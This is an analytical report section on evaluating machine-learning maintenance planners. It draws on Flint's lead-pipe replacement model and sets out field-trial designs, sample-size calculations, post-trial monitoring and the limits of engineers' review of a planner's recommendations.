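Explanations of the second kind can vary even when the decisions don't. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to imitate the same expert policy, then used model checking to find copies that behaved identically in every state they could reach. Those copies ranked the inputs differently. They were still equally safe in the model, so the ranking can't have been what made them safe. When the environment changed, the hidden differences did matter, and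 combining several copies could work better than relying on one.

A decision can be wrong even when its explanation is complete and accurate. The tree gives only routine maintenance to a bridge with 30 percent of its girder length in the worst state because 4.00 is greater than 3.88. Anyone can verify that comparison, but the treatment is still wrong. A model checker can prove that a policy meets a stated requirement, but only in the model, so any error in the deterioration rates carries over into the result.

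Explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy that achieved the best possible survival probability in its model. The analysis showed that the policy relied mainly on the doses a patient had already received, not on how the patient's condition was changing. A maintenance planner could likewise learn to follow the date of the last repair and largely ignore the latest inspection. It would do well in a simulator where repairs always last as expected, but badly on a road where a repair had failed early. An agency can check for this by worsening the inspection rating while keeping the repair date fixed, and seeing whether the recommended work changes.

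## What has happened when learned priorities were used in the field?

Every reinforcement-learning result described so far came from a simulator. Some simulators used data from real networks, such as Virginia's highways and the Swiss railways, but no crew did different work as a result, so those are case studies. Field evidence begins with a pilot, in which an agency follows the planner on a small part of its network. In advisory use, engineers see the planner's recommendations and make their own decisions. In operational use, the planner's list normally determines where crews go. The simulation studies can't show whether any agency has spent maintenance money on a reinforcement-learning planner's instructions, or what the results were.

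Flint, Michigan, used a predictive model with adaptive sampling to decide where to send crews in its programme to remove lead pipes. The model did not use reinforcement learning, and it predicted what a pipe was made of, not how it would deteriorate. The case is still useful because the city used the model, dropped it and then went back to it, and crews dug at almost 32,000 addresses during the programme.

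### How the model chose homes

In April 2014, a state-appointed emergency manager switched Flint's water supply to the Flint River to save money. Officials failed to treat the river water to prevent corrosion, and it leached lead from the service lines, the pipes that connect buildings to the water mains. The city then had to replace every hazardous line (any line containing lead or galvanized steel), but it didn't know where those lines were. Its records were more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and some annotated maps. In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) compared these records with lines that crews had since checked. About a quarter of the homes recorded as having copper lines had lead or galvanized steel in at least one section.

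The model gives each home a probability of having a hazardous line. An ensemble of decision trees makes a first estimate from the property's age, value and location, the old records, and earlier tests and inspections. A Bayesian layer then adjusts the estimate by area. The more holes crews have dug in an area, the more the estimate depends on that area's results rather than the city average.

The first excavations were a poor guide to the rest of Flint because officials had picked homes that were likely to have lead, mostly in three neighbourhoods. The researchers therefore urged the city to use hydrovac trucks, which expose a small piece of pipe with a water jet and a vacuum hose for about $250. They sent the trucks to some homes chosen at random and to others of particular interest, and retrained the model on the results. They recommend a version that concentrates inspections on homes where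 the predicted probability of lead is near 70 percent, because those results improve the model most.

Inspections can also pay for themselves. A replacement crew costs $5,000 if it finds a hazardous line and $2,500 if it finds only copper. If p is the probability that the line is hazardous, sending the crew without an inspection wastes (1 − p) × $2,500 on average, which exceeds the $250 cost of an inspection when p is below 90 percent. Driveways and pavements blocked 20 to 25 percent of the hydrovac attempts. At a 25 percent failure rate, the threshold drops to about 87 percent.

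On 1,606 homes kept out of training, the model was right 91.6 percent of the time. It recognised about 97 percent of the hazardous lines but also flagged about 27 percent of the safe ones. (One passage in the paper gives the two error rates the other way round, which doesn't fit its list of key results or the overall accuracy.)

For pipe replacements, the model's output was closer to advice than to an allocation. Abernethy and colleagues had wide discretion over where the hydrovac trucks went, but they concede that the model had less influence on which homes got new pipes, because politics and logistics mattered more there.

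### From 70 percent to 15

*How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019), an investigation republished from The Atlantic, reports that crews had dug at 8,833 homes by the end of 2017 and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70 percent. The programme's running totals show that several hundred of these digs took place in 2016, though some accounts assign them all to 2017.

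The city then gave a $5 million contract to AECOM, an engineering firm, which set the model aside. By mid-December 2018, its crews had dug at 10,531 properties and found 1,567 hazardous lines, a hit rate of about 15 percent.

| Period | Addresses checked | Hazardous lines | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, early 2016 | 36 | 33 | 92% |
| First results of the next phase, September 2016 | 171 | 165 | 96% |
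| Start of programme to end of 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 71% |
| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| 2019, most of the year | 3,863 | 1,413 | 37% |
| Whole programme, to August 2026 | 31,930 | 11,600 | 36% |

The model should not get all the credit for the 70 percent. Officials chose the homes in the first two rows without it, using signs such as high lead readings in the tap water and the presence of young children, and had the highest hit rates in the programme. Any method can achieve a high hit rate while work is limited to the worst streets.

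The 70 percent figure also understates the crews' success rate on replacement visits, because it includes hydrovac inspections of homes chosen to inform the model. Abernethy and colleagues report 81 percent for replacement visits alone.

### Why the city stopped following the list

A bad handover is part of the explanation. The first team's contract ended in October 2017, and AECOM's was not signed until 28 December, so the two teams never worked side by side. Alan Wong, AECOM's project manager, told The Atlantic that the firm had only a "heat map" of the city. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's creators, said his team had offered a probability for every address, and that Wong did not answer five emails he sent between January and May 2018.

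Wong also doubted that such a model could work. In a sworn statement reported by Bridge Michigan, he said he knew of no algorithm that could reliably predict the composition of pipes buried over 50 to 100 years. An appendix to the statement contained a map based on the model's predictions.

Karen Weaver, then the mayor, asked AECOM to work in every council ward because the administration didn't want to explain to a councillor why nothing was happening in their district. In the middle of 2018, crews found lead in lines that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes. Weaver then ordered full excavations and wanted crews to dig at every house in the selected areas, including those the model predicted were safe. Residents had complained that crews worked on a neighbour's house but not theirs.

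Officials had told these residents that their water was safe when it wasn't. Wong said the programme would have had to ask people who probably had copper lines to trust a computer model, and "the citizens are just not going to trust that." The model's list was designed to remove lead quickly, but Weaver wanted to prove to every household what its line was made of. A dig that uncovers copper serves that aim, even though it counts as a miss in the hit rate.

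But the mayor's choice hurt households that still had lead. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found 46 hazardous lines, or 4 percent. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted that 80 percent of digs would find lead, they dug at only 163 homes and found 156, or 96 percent.

### How much of the fall was avoidable

Crews worked on different homes before and after the handover. By 2018, they had already cleared many of the worst streets, so the hit rate would have fallen under any method. The final count in the City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* can be used to estimate roughly how far it would have fallen.

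Of the 31,930 addresses in that count, about 23,100 remained at the start of 2018. Crews later replaced roughly 5,400 lines at these addresses. The city also disconnected 1,380 lines during the programme. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) lists these as lead, but the city's own notice doesn't give their material, so the ranges below run from none of them being hazardous to all of them. The ranges also assume that all 1,380 were still in use at the start of 2018.

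| How crews choose 10,531 addresses in 2018 | Hazardous lines found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| As they actually did | 1,567 | 15% |
| At random | 2,450 to 3,080 | 23–29% |
| With perfect knowledge | 5,370 to 6,750 | 51–64% |

So even a perfect list could not have kept the hit rate at 70 percent over that many digs, and a good part of the drop was unavoidable. The rest was avoidable, because the crews did worse than they would have by choosing addresses at random. A statistical analysis submitted to the court reached the same conclusion, according to Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019). The estimate here is rough because the final count includes commercial buildings and may include addresses that were not available to crews in 2018.

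AECOM's choices also tested the model in a way that following it could not have, because a city that digs only where a model predicts lead never finds out what lies under the other homes. In 2018, crews dug thousands of holes where the model predicted little lead. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) compares the results with predictions made from earlier data. All three researchers also co-wrote the 2018 paper, so they were evaluating their own work, but the excavation records are public because of a lawsuit over the programme.

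In the five voting precincts where crews dug most, the model's predictions imply about 300 hazardous lines in 1,565 digs, but crews found about 130. Crews dug in only three precincts near the top of the model's list. There, the predictions imply about 63 hazardous lines in 74 digs, and crews found about 73. The model put the precincts in broadly the right order, but its probabilities were too high in the safe areas and too low in the dangerous ones. These errors matter more for estimating the cost of the whole job than for deciding where to dig next, which depends mostly on the order.

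The researchers' early forecast of the total was much too high. In late 2016, they estimated that the city would need to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 lines. Michigan Ross, the university's business school, reported that they believed three in four houses had lead in their lines. Crews eventually replaced about 11,600. Flint's many empty houses may explain part of the gap, since they made it unclear how many homes to count, but the forecast also relied on early digs at homes chosen as likely to have lead.

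AECOM, the contractor, was wrong about where to dig, but it and the city came closer on the number of hazardous lines. Wong argued in 2018 that the hit rate would fall as crews reached newer districts and that there was no reason to expect more than 18,000 hazardous lines. That conclusion was correct, although the plaintiffs in the lawsuit attacked the city's method for reaching it, and the method may well have been poor.

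By late 2018, with thousands more results, the model's creators estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. The city later replaced about 3,800 more lines and disconnected up to 1,380. The true number was therefore between about 3,800 and 5,200, which is either below their range or near the bottom of it.

None of this shows that the city needed machine learning. The old records, construction history and first digs all pointed to the older streets in central Flint. A list sorted by house age might have avoided much of the waste in 2018 and would have been easier to explain at a public meeting.

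### Back to the model, by court order

A 2017 settlement of the lawsuit required the city to find and replace hazardous lines. In February 2019 the parties agreed that the city would return to the model, and the court adopted the agreement in March. *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, published by NRDC, one of the plaintiffs, describes a priority list of up to 5,200 addresses. With limited exceptions, crews had to finish the list before digging anywhere else.

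In *MLive* (2019), BlueConduit, the company that the model's creators founded, summarises a local news report on the results for most of that year. Crews found hazardous lines at 64 percent of the homes on the list and at 3 percent of the others. This is a better comparison than 2017 against 2018, because it covers one year of one programme. It still compares homes that the model ranked high with homes that it ranked low, so it supports the ranking but doesn't show how another method would have done.

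The two rates and the year's totals imply that about 1,700 of the 3,863 digs were at homes off the list, where crews found roughly 50 hazardous lines. Some of these digs may date from before the order, but the court-approved priority list still did not prevent a large amount of off-list work in the year it took effect.

The court also limited the list to setting the order of digs. By October 2020, the city wanted to skip nearly all of the 180 homes in two neighbourhoods because it believed they were too new to have lead. The model predicted 48 hazardous lines there. That may have been too many, given the model's record in low-lead precincts, but eight earlier digs in the two neighbourhoods had found three hazardous lines. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan told the city to dig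 at all of them unless the residents declined. The judge wrote that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority". Under the settlement, only excavation counted as proof of what a line was made of.

That ruling changes what the model was worth. Webb and colleagues calculate the cost of each replaced line from the hit rate r as

cost = $5,000 + $3,000 × (1/r − 1)

where $3,000 is their figure for a dig that finds only copper. At a hit rate of 70 percent, the cost is about $6,300 per line, and at 15 percent it is $22,000. (The second figure is probably too high for 2018, when crews did some of the digging with cheaper hydrovac trucks.) But the city ended up digging almost everywhere, and 18,950 of the addresses had copper. It would have had to pay for most of those holes sooner or later, in whatever order it dug them.

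The order did change how long people waited. About 3,800 of the lines that crews eventually replaced were still in use at the end of 2018. Schwartz himself supported checking every line, as he told Michigan Public in *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*. He wanted to use the model to decide which homes came first.

The work took far longer than the court had planned. The pandemic interrupted it, and crews needed permission from owners, some of whom refused or could not be reached. A better model would not have secured that permission. In March 2024 the judge found the city in contempt for failing to carry out an earlier order on outreach, reporting and the repair of dug-up property, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. Crews removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026.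 Michigan EGLE's *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026) puts the cost of the effort at roughly $140 million.

### What carries over to assets that deteriorate slowly

In Flint, a full excavation showed the same day whether the model had been right. When an agency renews a water main, nobody finds out when the old pipe would have burst, so the agency can't calculate a hit rate for a renewal planner or check the planner's choices month by month as Flint could.

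Digging up one pipe doesn't change whether the pipe next door is lead, so Abernethy and colleagues could replay Flint's 2016 and 2017 work in a different order and know exactly what each visit would have found. In this replay, their method cut wasted replacement visits from 18.8 percent to 2 percent and the cost per replaced line by 10.7 percent. Nobody can replay a water-main programme this way, because its records don't show how each main would have aged under different treatment. The Flint result therefore supports using learned rankings to find hidden faults, but gives hardly any support to the claim that a planner can time renewals well over decades.

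The need for representative inspections does carry over. Flint's first digs were badly unrepresentative of the city, and an agency that inspects only its worst bridges or pipes will train its planner on similarly skewed data. The agency has to spend some of its inspection budget on assets that nobody expects to be in bad condition. It also needs to check its inspections against a more reliable method, since hydrovac digging in Flint missed some of the lead.

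Flint's political trouble would also arise with bridges or roads. A planner that maximises condition per dollar may send nothing to some districts for years, and their councillors will object. If the agency wants a minimum amount of work in every district, it can add that as a constraint and calculate how much it worsens overall condition or risk. In Flint, the demand for work in every ward came after the researchers had built their list, and nobody had to state in advance how many lead pipes it would leave in the ground.

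The slow correction is less encouraging. Webb and colleagues report that the hit rate stayed below 20 percent in every month of 2018. Although the city had that evidence, a rival list and a lawsuit, the court did not order a return to the model until almost 15 months after AECOM's contract was signed. The first clear evidence that a list of bridge repairs was poor might take even longer to appear.

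## How could a field trial show that the planner is better?

The evidence from Flint comes from digs in different streets and different years, because nobody planned a comparison between the model and the contractor's choices. In a field trial, the agency decides in advance what it will compare. It can build up to a full trial in four stages: run the planner without acting on it, inspect the assets on which the planner and the engineers disagree, give the planner a small reserved budget, and compare whole districts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for safety-critical systems, with full use only after the operators have tested their monitoring and their way of switching back.

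### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the planner runs on live data and the agency stores its recommendations without acting on them. The engineers shouldn't see the recommendations during the run, because that could influence their own programme, which is meant to be the comparison.

Running a planner in shadow mode first tests the data it receives. *The silent trial* describes a medical model that predicts a kidney blockage in infants. When the team ran it silently on new patients, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The patients' ages and the image format had changed, among other things. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. A new inspection form or measuring vehicle could cause the same problem for a maintenance planner.

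A live run also keeps future information out of the test. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict which tenants facing eviction would become homeless. An early version relied heavily on whether a tenant's age was missing from the records. Staff had often filled in the age later, when the tenant came to them for help. A pipe database has the same problem if crews record a main's material only when they dig it up to repair a break.

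A live run can also check short-term forecasts. Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk*, used records up to the end of 2015 to pick the 52 city blocks in Syracuse, New York, whose water mains were most likely to break within three years. In the first two years, those blocks had 33 breaks. The city has about 200 breaks a year on 5,263 blocks, so 52 blocks chosen at random would have had about four. The city was already using the scores in its planning, so this was not a pure shadow run. A simple ranking by past breaks would probably have done well too. In tests on older records, mains broke within three years on 48 percent of its top blocks, compared with 62 percent of the model's.

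Allegheny County ran its model in shadow mode for a year. Of the 100 tenants on the model's list, 22 used homelessness services within 12 months, compared with about 2 in 100 of all tenants facing eviction. But in historical tests, a rule that ranked tenants by how recently they had been homeless found between 8 and 21 such tenants per list, so one list of 100 can't show that the model beats the rule. An agency should also run its baseline policy in shadow mode and score both lists.

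Only 12 of the 100 tenants received rental assistance, so the shadow run can't show how many of the other 88 the assistance would have kept housed. Shadow mode has the same limit in maintenance, because the crews follow the engineers' programme. It can show that the planner's programme fits the budget, the available crews and the permitted road closures, but it can't test a strategy that takes several years. If the planner reserves money for a large renewal next year, the engineers will have spent it by then.

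### Inspecting the disagreements

Mate and colleagues point out that assets the planner and the engineers would treat the same way only add noise to a trial, because their outcomes don't depend on which policy the agency follows. The agency learns more from assets that only the planner or only the engineers would treat.

A field trial could compare 40 assets chosen at random from those that only the planner would renew with 40 chosen at random from those that only the engineers would renew. Inspectors would rate their condition without knowing which list each asset came from. If 24 of the planner's assets and 14 of the engineers' are in poor condition, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. A single rating is often off by a point, so two teams should rate each asset, or a crew should measure something physical, such as the remaining thickness of a pipe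 wall.

This shows which list is better at finding assets in poor condition now, but not which assets the agency should renew this year. A pipe in fair condition may need renewing this year if it is a hospital's only supply, while one in poor condition under a quiet street may be able to wait.

### A small reserved budget

The agency can then set aside perhaps a tenth of its renewal budget for mains on which the planner and the engineers disagree. It pairs each main that only the planner would renew with one of similar length and cost that only the engineers would renew. It tosses a coin to decide which of the two to renew, then records breaks on the other. If the planner's unrenewed mains break more often than the engineers' unrenewed mains, the planner was better at finding mains that were about to break. The agency should also record what each break costs, because the engineers may have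 chosen a main for its importance rather than its chance of breaking.

A reserved budget also shows whether the organisation will carry out the planner's projects. Senegal's tax authority tested this on a much larger scale, in an experiment reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues. Inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than the inspectors', and the algorithm's audits detected 89 percent less evasion. Another version of the study puts the difference in evasion at 47 percent, so its direction is more certain than its size. According to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the researchers suggested alternating between the two lists, but the tax authority set the order itself, based on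 complexity and staff capacity.

A maintenance trial should count every project on the planner's list, including those that crews never started. If crews skip the awkward jobs, counting only the finished ones will make the planner's costs look too low.

### Comparing whole programmes

To measure the effect of a whole programme, an agency has to compare groups that each have their own budget. The closest published example is SAHELI, a system that schedules health workers' phone calls for ARMMAN, an Indian charity. ARMMAN sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, but many stop listening. SAHELI models each woman as an MDP with two states, listening or not, and each week it selects the women whom a call should help most. This kind of model is called a restless bandit, because the state of the people who aren't selected keeps changing too. Infrastructure assets also deteriorate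 while they are unfunded, so the same kind of model applies to them.

In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. One group got no extra calls, one got about 225 calls a week chosen by the planner, and one got the same number in simple rotation. Comparing the planner's group with the rotation group separates the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of making calls. Listening declined in every group, but the planner's group lost 32 percent less than the group without calls and 28 percent less than the rotation group.

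*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports p-values of 0.044 for the first comparison and 0.098 for the second. The second comparison, which is fairer, therefore misses the usual 5 percent threshold, even with 23,003 participants. In a later trial with 9,000 women, a planner built in a similar way reduced the loss by 10 percent, while a version trained directly on the quality of its decisions reduced it by 31 percent. An agency therefore probably can't determine the size of the benefit from one good trial.

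A fixed number of calls also complicates the statistics, because calling one woman means not calling another. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, show that this violates the assumptions of standard tests, and derive confidence intervals that account for it. Mate and colleagues (2023) reduce the noise by hypothetically swapping participants between groups. If a swap would have left everyone's treatment unchanged, the result of the swapped trial is already known. Averaging over all such swaps cut the error by up to about 70 percent.

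For pipes and roads, the natural groups are districts, and the agency should choose at random which ones follow the planner. If every district is to get it eventually, the agency can instead randomise the order in which they start, which is called a stepped-wedge trial. *Evaluation of a novel device for the management of high blood pressure*, the protocol for a trial in pregnancy care, restricts the random order so that places with many medical emergencies don't bunch together at the start or the end. Districts with many breaks would need to be spread out in the same way. Analysts also have to compare districts within the same year, because a harsh winter late in the trial would mostly affect districts that had already switched.

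Stepped introduction suits measures that work quickly. If a district switches to the planner in year four of a five-year trial, the trial will end before the planner has had much effect on the district's pipes. Once the last district has switched, no districts without the planner remain for comparison.

Sharing money or crews between districts can distort the results of either design. Suppose two districts share a crew that does 100 jobs a year, and each job prevents one break. With 50 jobs each, each district would have 150 breaks. If the planner's district takes 60 jobs and leaves 40 for the other, it will have 140 breaks and the other will have 160. The planner will appear to have prevented 20 breaks, but the total will still be 300. Each district therefore needs its own budget and crew hours, fixed before the trial, and the agency should log any emergency help one district gives the other.

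Improvements from extra staff can also look like the result of better planning. *Evaluating Cellular Instrumentation on Rural Handpumps to Improve Service Delivery* (Nagel, Beach and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways of maintaining 181 handpumps in Rwanda. The typical repair took about 152 days under the usual arrangement, 57 days with technicians on regular rounds, and 21 days when a manager used sensor data to send out a crew. But the sensor group also had a dedicated repair team, according to a University of North Carolina policy digest (UNC, 2018), so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

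Before the draw, engineers should exclude from the trial every asset that needs urgent work, such as a bridge with a cracked main girder, and repair it whichever district it is in. The trial's result then doesn't apply to such assets. In Allegheny County, Vajiac and colleagues worried that a randomised trial would deny rent money to people who would otherwise have received it. An agency can reduce this problem by randomising only among projects that can safely wait, when it can't afford them all this year. If a postponed asset suddenly gets worse, engineers should fix it at once, but analysts should still count it in its original group so that the results include the planner's worst mistakes.

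### How large the trial has to be

*Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, a trial in Ethiopia, uses a standard formula for comparing two event rates. The amount of observation needed in each group is

Y = (z₁ + z₂)² · (λ₀ + λ₁) / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

Here λ₀ and λ₁ are the yearly rates under the old and new policies. At 95 percent confidence, z₁ is 1.96, and the trial has at most a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. At 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84, and the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size.

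Suppose the planner cuts water-main breaks from 10 to 8 per 100 km a year, or from 0.10 to 0.08 per km. Y is then 7.84 × 0.18 / 0.0004, or about 3,500 km-years per group. If the planner cuts a rare failure from 2 to 1 per 10,000 assets a year, Y is 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 asset-years per group. An agency with 2,000 bridges, half in each group, would need to run that trial for about 235 years.

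These figures assume that assets fail independently. In a comparison of districts, soil, traffic and water pressure make some districts worse than others under any policy. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the number of districts needed in each group as

c = 1 + (z₁ + z₂)² · [ (λ₀ + λ₁)/y + k² · (λ₀² + λ₁²) ] / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

where y is the amount of observation in each district and k measures how much the true rates vary between districts. According to *Universal Testing and Treatment as an HIV Prevention Strategy*, a k of 0.25 means that most rates lie roughly between half and one and a half times the average.

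| Illustrative change | Per group, no clustering | Per group, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 8 breaks per 100 km a year | 3,500 km-years | 14,500 km-years (29 districts of 100 km, 5 years) |
| 2 to 1 failures per 10,000 a year | 235,000 asset-years | 320,000 asset-years (16 agencies with 2,000 bridges, 10 years) |

Clustering quadruples the size of the first trial, and its two groups would need nearly four times as much pipe as Pittsburgh has. Extending the trial wouldn't help much, because the formula requires at least 22 districts per group however long it runs. Adjusting for each district's earlier break rate would help more. Twelve districts per group would be enough if the adjustment reduced k to 0.10.

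The formulas also assume that the planner has its full effect from the first day. A utility that replaces 1 percent of its mains a year has replaced 5 percent after five years. Suppose the planner and the engineers choose entirely different mains, and new mains never break. For the overall rates to differ by 2 breaks per 100 km in the fifth year, the mains the planner chose must have had 40 more breaks per 100 km a year than those the engineers chose. If they had 10 more, the overall rates would differ by 0.5, and detecting a fall from 10 to 9.5 breaks per 100 km a year takes about 61,000 km-years per group.

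The coin-toss design needs far less data because it tracks only the disputed mains. If the planner's picks that lose the toss have 40 breaks per 100 km a year and the engineers' have 20, the first formula gives about 118 km-years per group. A utility that reserved a tenth of a programme as large as Milwaukee's would need more than 14 years to collect this, but ten such utilities together could do it in under five. Breaks tend to recur on the same mains, so the trial would actually need somewhat more data.

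### When early indicators mislead

An agency will want to judge the planner by changes in condition, emergency repairs and cost overruns because they appear within a year or two. These indicators are useful only if improvements in them lead to fewer failures or lower costs later. In India, according to the International Growth Centre, machine learning identified fake firms accurately but didn't necessarily improve tax enforcement, because the models' predictions didn't match what the law could punish.

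SAHELI's first trials measured only whether women listened, and the system went into service in 2022. Its developers later checked this indicator in a study that interviewed 1,554 women (or possibly, in some cases, their relatives). The study compared women whom health workers had called with similar women whom the planner had selected but nobody had called. The average score for still taking calcium after the birth rose from 0.24 to 0.31 (p = 0.041), and for iron from 0.23 to 0.28 (p = 0.098). The survey covered various health topics, and Verma and colleagues highlight three questions that improved, so chance may explain part of the result. The comparison also measures the effect of a call, not whether the planner chooses whom to call better than a simple rotation would.

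Britain's railways show how a service measure can improve while the outlook for the assets gets worse. ORR's *Annual assessment of Network Rail 2025 to 2026* (2026), by the rail regulator, reports that passenger train cancellations fell from 4.1 to 3.5 percent in a year, largely because of the train operators. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, cut its planned renewals in England and Wales to 83 percent of the original five-year plan and now expects to miss its target for asset condition. No learned planner was involved in these cuts, but one that made them could have scored well in a trial that judged it by cancellations.

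Average condition can improve even as the risk of collapse rises. Suppose a planner uses light repairs to raise 100 of an agency's 1,000 bridges from a rating of 6 to 7, but lets five others fall from 4 to 2. The average rating rises by 0.09. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 100 for a bridge rated 2, 1 in 2,000 for one rated 4 and 1 in 100,000 for all the others, the expected number of collapses rises almost fivefold, from 0.012 to 0.060 a year. Even so, there is a 74 percent chance that no bridge would collapse during a five-year trial. The agency should therefore also track the number of assets in the worst states.

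The trial should also count failures that are common enough to show a trend. Rail Engineer reports that broken rails in Britain rose from about 670 in 1994 to 952 in 1999/2000, partly because of heavier traffic. Emergency repairs could also be counted, but a mild winter reduces them too. Cost overruns are quick to measure, but a planner can reduce them by putting off the hardest jobs, such as work on mains under railways and busy junctions.

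### Monitoring after the trial

Even a successful trial tests the planner only under the prices, weather and traffic of the trial years. Agencies have few good examples to follow after the trial ends. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI systems, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use.

One basic check is to repeat the backtest's calibration test every year. If the model predicts 50 breaks in plastic mains and 75 occur, the agency can recalibrate it by multiplying its predicted risks for plastic mains by 1.5. Recalibration can change the planner's choices, so the new version should go back into shadow mode before it controls any money. Recalibration becomes harder as the planner guides more of the work, because crews renew the mains with the highest predicted risk before those mains can break.

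If inspections follow the planner's priorities, they also miss its errors about the assets it ranks low. Suppose a utility inspects the 100 pipes that its planner ranks riskiest and never looks at the other 900. The model predicts that 2 percent of those 900 (18 pipes) are in poor condition, but the true figure is 6 percent (54 pipes). The inspections will never reveal this error. If the utility also inspected 50 of the 900 at random each year, it would expect to find nine poor pipes in three years, instead of the three the model predicts. If the model were right, the probability of finding nine or more would be less than 1 percent. In the Senegalese experiment, about a tenth of the shorter desk audits were chosen at random, which is a reasonable share to copy.

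The agency should also write down in advance what will make it stop the trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends predefined stopping criteria for limited rollouts of language models. A maintenance trial needs them at least as much, because people will have reasons to explain away bad results once they appear. The agency should pause the planner immediately after some events, such as a serious failure of an asset whose repair the planner postponed. For slower trends, it needs a statistical limit that allows for repeated checks. If it tests each year's results separately at the 5 percent level for five years, it has a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing at the 1 percent level reduces that chance to about 5 percent but makes real harm harder to detect. Since pausing a good planner for a few months usually does less harm than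 continuing with a bad one, the agency can reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit.

A communications network returns to its old behaviour almost at once when operators restore the old controller, but a utility that switches off a maintenance planner is left with the renewals the planner postponed. Suppose the utility can afford 20 renewals a year, and over three years the planner postpones 60 that the engineers would have made and spends the money on other pipes. Replacing those 60 old mains would then take the whole renewal budget for three years, or longer if prices have risen. Before the trial starts, the agency should therefore limit how many of the engineers' renewals the planner can postpone, and set aside enough money for the most urgent ones in case the trial has to stop.

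## What can engineers reviewing the recommendations catch?

Even after a successful field trial, most agencies will still want engineers to check the planner's programme before funding it. The protection this gives depends on the share of bad recommendations the engineers catch and the share of good ones they reject.

Suppose a planner recommends 200 projects and 10 of them are bad. The reviewers catch 40 percent of the bad projects and reject 10 percent of the good ones. They stop four bad projects, let six through and reject 19 good ones. This reduces the share of bad projects in the programme from 5 percent to 3.4 percent. If nothing replaces the rejected projects, the review is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a bad project is at least 4.75 times the loss from rejecting a good one.

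The agency sees only that reviewers rejected 23 of 200 projects, which looks like careful checking. If the planner got worse and 20 of its 200 projects were bad, the same reviewers would reject 26 and let 12 bad ones through. The programme would then contain twice as many bad projects, with only three more rejections. If the reviewers approve all 200, either the planner made no mistakes or nobody read the list. Having a human approve every project is therefore not yet evidence of safety.

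### From bad data to a bad programme

Bad data is often the easiest problem to catch. ASCE (2026) describes a project in which a bridge's identification number sometimes changed, so a developer had to write programs to link the bridge's records into one history. An engineer who knows that a bridge dates from 1962 will be suspicious if its record starts in 2009. But the engineer has to see the start date, and can't catch an error that looks plausible.

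Engineers can draw on local knowledge that no database holds. Newstream's *AI už ví, kde se silnice začne rozpadat*, a Czech article on road-management software, lists local traffic, planned closures and links with other construction work among the information a model may lack. A director of VARS, which develops such software, says in the article that experienced road managers still have to put the results in context.

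A Texas study shows how much such knowledge can change a programme. *Bridging the Gap between Network and Project Selection Levels in Pavement Management* (Gurganus, 2011) compared the state pavement system's estimates of need with the projects that three districts built from 2007 to 2009, and found little agreement. The system could not account for the districts' priorities or use several years of condition data together. Gurganus then asked decision-makers in one district how much weight they gave to different factors, and used those weights to produce a new list, which closely matched the district's actual projects in three counties. The match shows that an agency can write down much of what its engineers consider, but it does not show that the engineers chose the right roads.

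An engineer judging a single project has to decide whether this bridge needs this treatment this year. They can visit the site, read the inspection report and compare the price with similar jobs, but they can still miss things. Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, ran a simulated drone inspection with and without an AI assistant that was right 80 percent of the time. In both conditions, people's vigilance and how they scanned the scene affected their performance.

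A multi-year programme is much harder to judge, because every part can look reasonable when the total is not. Suppose 25 bridge decks come due for renewal each year and the budget covers 20. Every year the planner leaves out the five on the quietest roads. Each overdue deck has a 1 percent chance of an emergency closure each year, which a reviewer could sensibly accept for any one deck. After ten years, 50 decks are overdue, and renewing them would use up the budget for two and a half years. The chance of at least one emergency closure in a year has risen from 5 to about 40 percent, even if no overdue deck has become riskier.

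Rejecting the deferrals one at a time wouldn't help, since each deck that goes back into the programme pushes another one out. The reviewer has to work out whether a different programme would leave a smaller backlog for the same money, or whether the budget is too small, and can't tell which from a project sheet. Engineers also get little practice at this, because they rarely find out how another ten-year programme would have turned out.

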